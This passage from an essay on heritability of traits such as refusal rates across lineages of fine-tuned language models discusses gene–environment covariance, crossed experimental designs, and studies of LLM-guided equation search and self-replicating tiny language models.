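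Software that fills in the same fields for everyone who uses it could produce such clusters. About 30% of derivatives have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Many developers may therefore have accepted a default setting, so a directed change is not necessarily a designed one. One of the tags also names the model's parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so it may account for some of the resemblance between siblings.

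Popular parents also have a large influence on the averages, because a model with 500 derivatives contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings, while a model with two contributes one.

Most importantly, metadata do not measure a model's behavior. A developer can change a model's license without changing its weights, and a model listed as English-only may still answer in French. Two derivatives with identical listings can have very different refusal rates. The same comparison would be informative for refusal, but it would require testing a parent and at least two of its derivatives in each of many families.

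### Matching recipes to base models

AI developers who choose a training recipe to suit the base model create what geneticists call a gene–environment correlation, as farmers do when they give more feed to their most productive cows. Developers may have good reason to do this, since Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually worked better with training data that the base model already predicted well.

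When base models and recipes are correlated, the variance has an extra term. Leaving chance and interactions aside:

V_P = V_base + V_recipe + 2 Cov(base, recipe)

Suppose derivatives of base model A refuse 80% of harmful prompts after a cautious recipe and 60% after a permissive one, while derivatives of base model B refuse 70% and 50%. Under either recipe, A's derivatives have a refusal rate 10 percentage points higher than B's. The table shows what a survey with equal numbers of derivatives from each base model would find.

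| Share given the cautious recipe | A's average | B's average | Gap | Base model's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of A's derivatives, 20% of B's | 76 | 54 | 22 | 65% |
| Half of each | 70 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| 20% of A's derivatives, 80% of B's | 64 | 66 | −2 | 2% |

V_base is 25 and V_recipe is 100 in every row. The covariance is 30 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −30 at the bottom, so the total variance is 185, 125 or 65. Developers' habits alone can double A's apparent advantage or reverse it. The 22-point gap correctly describes what users would find if they picked public derivatives at random, but it is wrong as an estimate of what A's weights contribute.

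Randomly assigning each derivative a recipe, regardless of its base model, makes the expected covariance between recipe and base model zero. It also breaks any link between the base model and unrecorded influences, such as how carefully a developer cleaned the data. Statistical adjustment can't do this because it works only for recorded influences.

Small experiments can still be unbalanced by chance. If seven of A's ten derivatives got the cautious recipe but only three of B's did, the gap would be 18 points. The crossed design avoids this by giving every base model each recipe equally often.

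A drawback of identical recipes, however, is that real developers adjust their settings to the model. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing pretraining datasets, also used one training procedure throughout, because tuning it for each dataset would have made the effect of data quality hard to separate from the effect of tuning effort. The results therefore show how the datasets compare under that procedure, not how good a model each could produce with settings tuned for it. A compromise for base models would be to standardize the effort instead of the settings, for example by allowing ten trial runs for each base model and keeping the best settings.

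Base models can strongly influence the models fine-tuned from them even when differences in developers' habits are ruled out. Harada and colleagues mapped 757 models they had fine-tuned themselves, using the probabilities each model gave to answers on 1,950 test questions. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data. For three base models, the researchers also saved copies during fine-tuning, and these moved toward a common region whatever the dataset, while the base models' identities persisted. The map doesn't measure how much of the variance the base model explains, and answer probabilities may depend more on the base model than refusal does.

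### Two artificial lineages

Two 2026 studies show that design and inheritance are separate. In one, language models deliberately revised their predecessors' work, but little of value accumulated. In the other, accidental errors led to large improvements.

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) examined a common way of using language models to find equations that fit scientific data. The model proposes formulas, a program scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt as parents for the model to improve. Li compared this with asking for new formulas from scratch, giving each method 100 requests per problem on 25 problems, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

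| Method | Median error on new data | Runs solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising selected parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Fresh proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Combining several parents | 0.200 | 11 |

Revisions were no better than fresh proposals, and formulas that combined parents were worse, although nearly 99% of them were valid. The quality of the initial proposals predicted almost perfectly which runs would succeed. Useful terms from the parents survived only weakly in later formulas.

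Li then collected the terms from all the fresh proposals and used an ordinary search program to look for the best combination. This solved 50 of the 75 runs. Repeating the process for four more generations didn't reliably increase that number, and in one version it fell to 38. The language model had supplied good terms, but its revisions didn't preserve and build on them.

These results come from equations, whose terms are easy to separate and recombine. The coding agents in the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved over generations, but the study compared ways of choosing parents and didn't test whether the same number of fresh attempts would have done as well.

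*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a system in which no one designs the changes from one generation to the next. The "genome" is a short program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce the program's own text. The trained model then writes out a copy, which trains the next model. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes copying mistakes, which are the mutations.

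In the first version, every mistake broke the program. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores. In one copy, a random mistake changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 of that model's offspring inherited the exact misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Hintze next gave 100 poor copiers a fixed computing budget, so that those that used less computing and copied more accurately left more working offspring. The original copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time, but after 16 generations the average was 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from the same two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two lines of settings.

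In another experiment, a lineage evolved a controller for a simple game and reached a perfect score after 107 steps. An ordinary program that made random changes to the controller improved about as fast, so the language model's mistakes don't seem to have been directed toward better play.

Human design still played a part. Hintze worked with a coding model that wrote the first genomes, and gave the programs adjustable settings so that mutations could change them without breaking them. The evolving models were also far smaller than any useful assistant. But the comparison with Li's experiment suggests that progress over generations depends more on whether later generations keep changes than on whether those changes are intended. Ordinary fine-tuning can combine intended changes with exact copying, because each derivative starts with all of its parent's weights.

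Hintze notes that a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file can't evolve, because its copies never vary. In public lineages, the variation comes from the recipes used to make new models.

### Keeping heritability or replacing it

Nettle argues that researchers might do better to study culture without comparing it to genes. People remember the comparison but forget its qualifications, and it leads them to look for selection when they should study transmission. The ancestry of AI models may also be too complicated to trace. A model merged from three others and trained on text from hundreds more has so many parents that the word "parent" loses much of its meaning. Two models that keep learning from each other's output are neither parent nor offspring.

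A company choosing a model learns more from the individual effects of base models and recipes than from a variance share. In the example with A and B, a company that needs a refusal rate of at least 75% can tell from the individual effects that only A with the cautious recipe will do, but it can't tell this from the base model's 20% share. Unlike A's 10-point advantage, the share also changes with the popularity of the recipes.

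Deliberate design also makes old heritability figures less dependable. Developers who learn that a base model's derivatives tend to lose their caution can write a recipe to fix this, whereas cattle genes don't change in response to a published estimate. Direct estimates don't cover a new recipe either, but a tester can add it to the experiment and measure its effect on each base model.

Even so, direct estimates can't entirely replace variance shares, because BLUP needs the share to correct the average for a base model with only a few derivatives.

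Variance shares are also practical for large populations. Nobody can test every recipe in use on thousands of base models, and many recipes are undocumented, but a representative sample can show how closely models derived from the same base resemble each other. Shares have no units, so they can also be used to compare traits such as refusal and mathematical ability, and none of these uses depends on random mutation.

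A crossed experiment can report effects in percentage points and the share of variance associated with the base model, with a list of the base models and recipes that share covers. It is reasonable to call the share a heritability if the derivatives started from copies of the base models' weights and the recipes were assigned independently of the base model. For a survey of public models, "variance associated with the base model" is more accurate, because some of that variance may come from the developers who chose the model.
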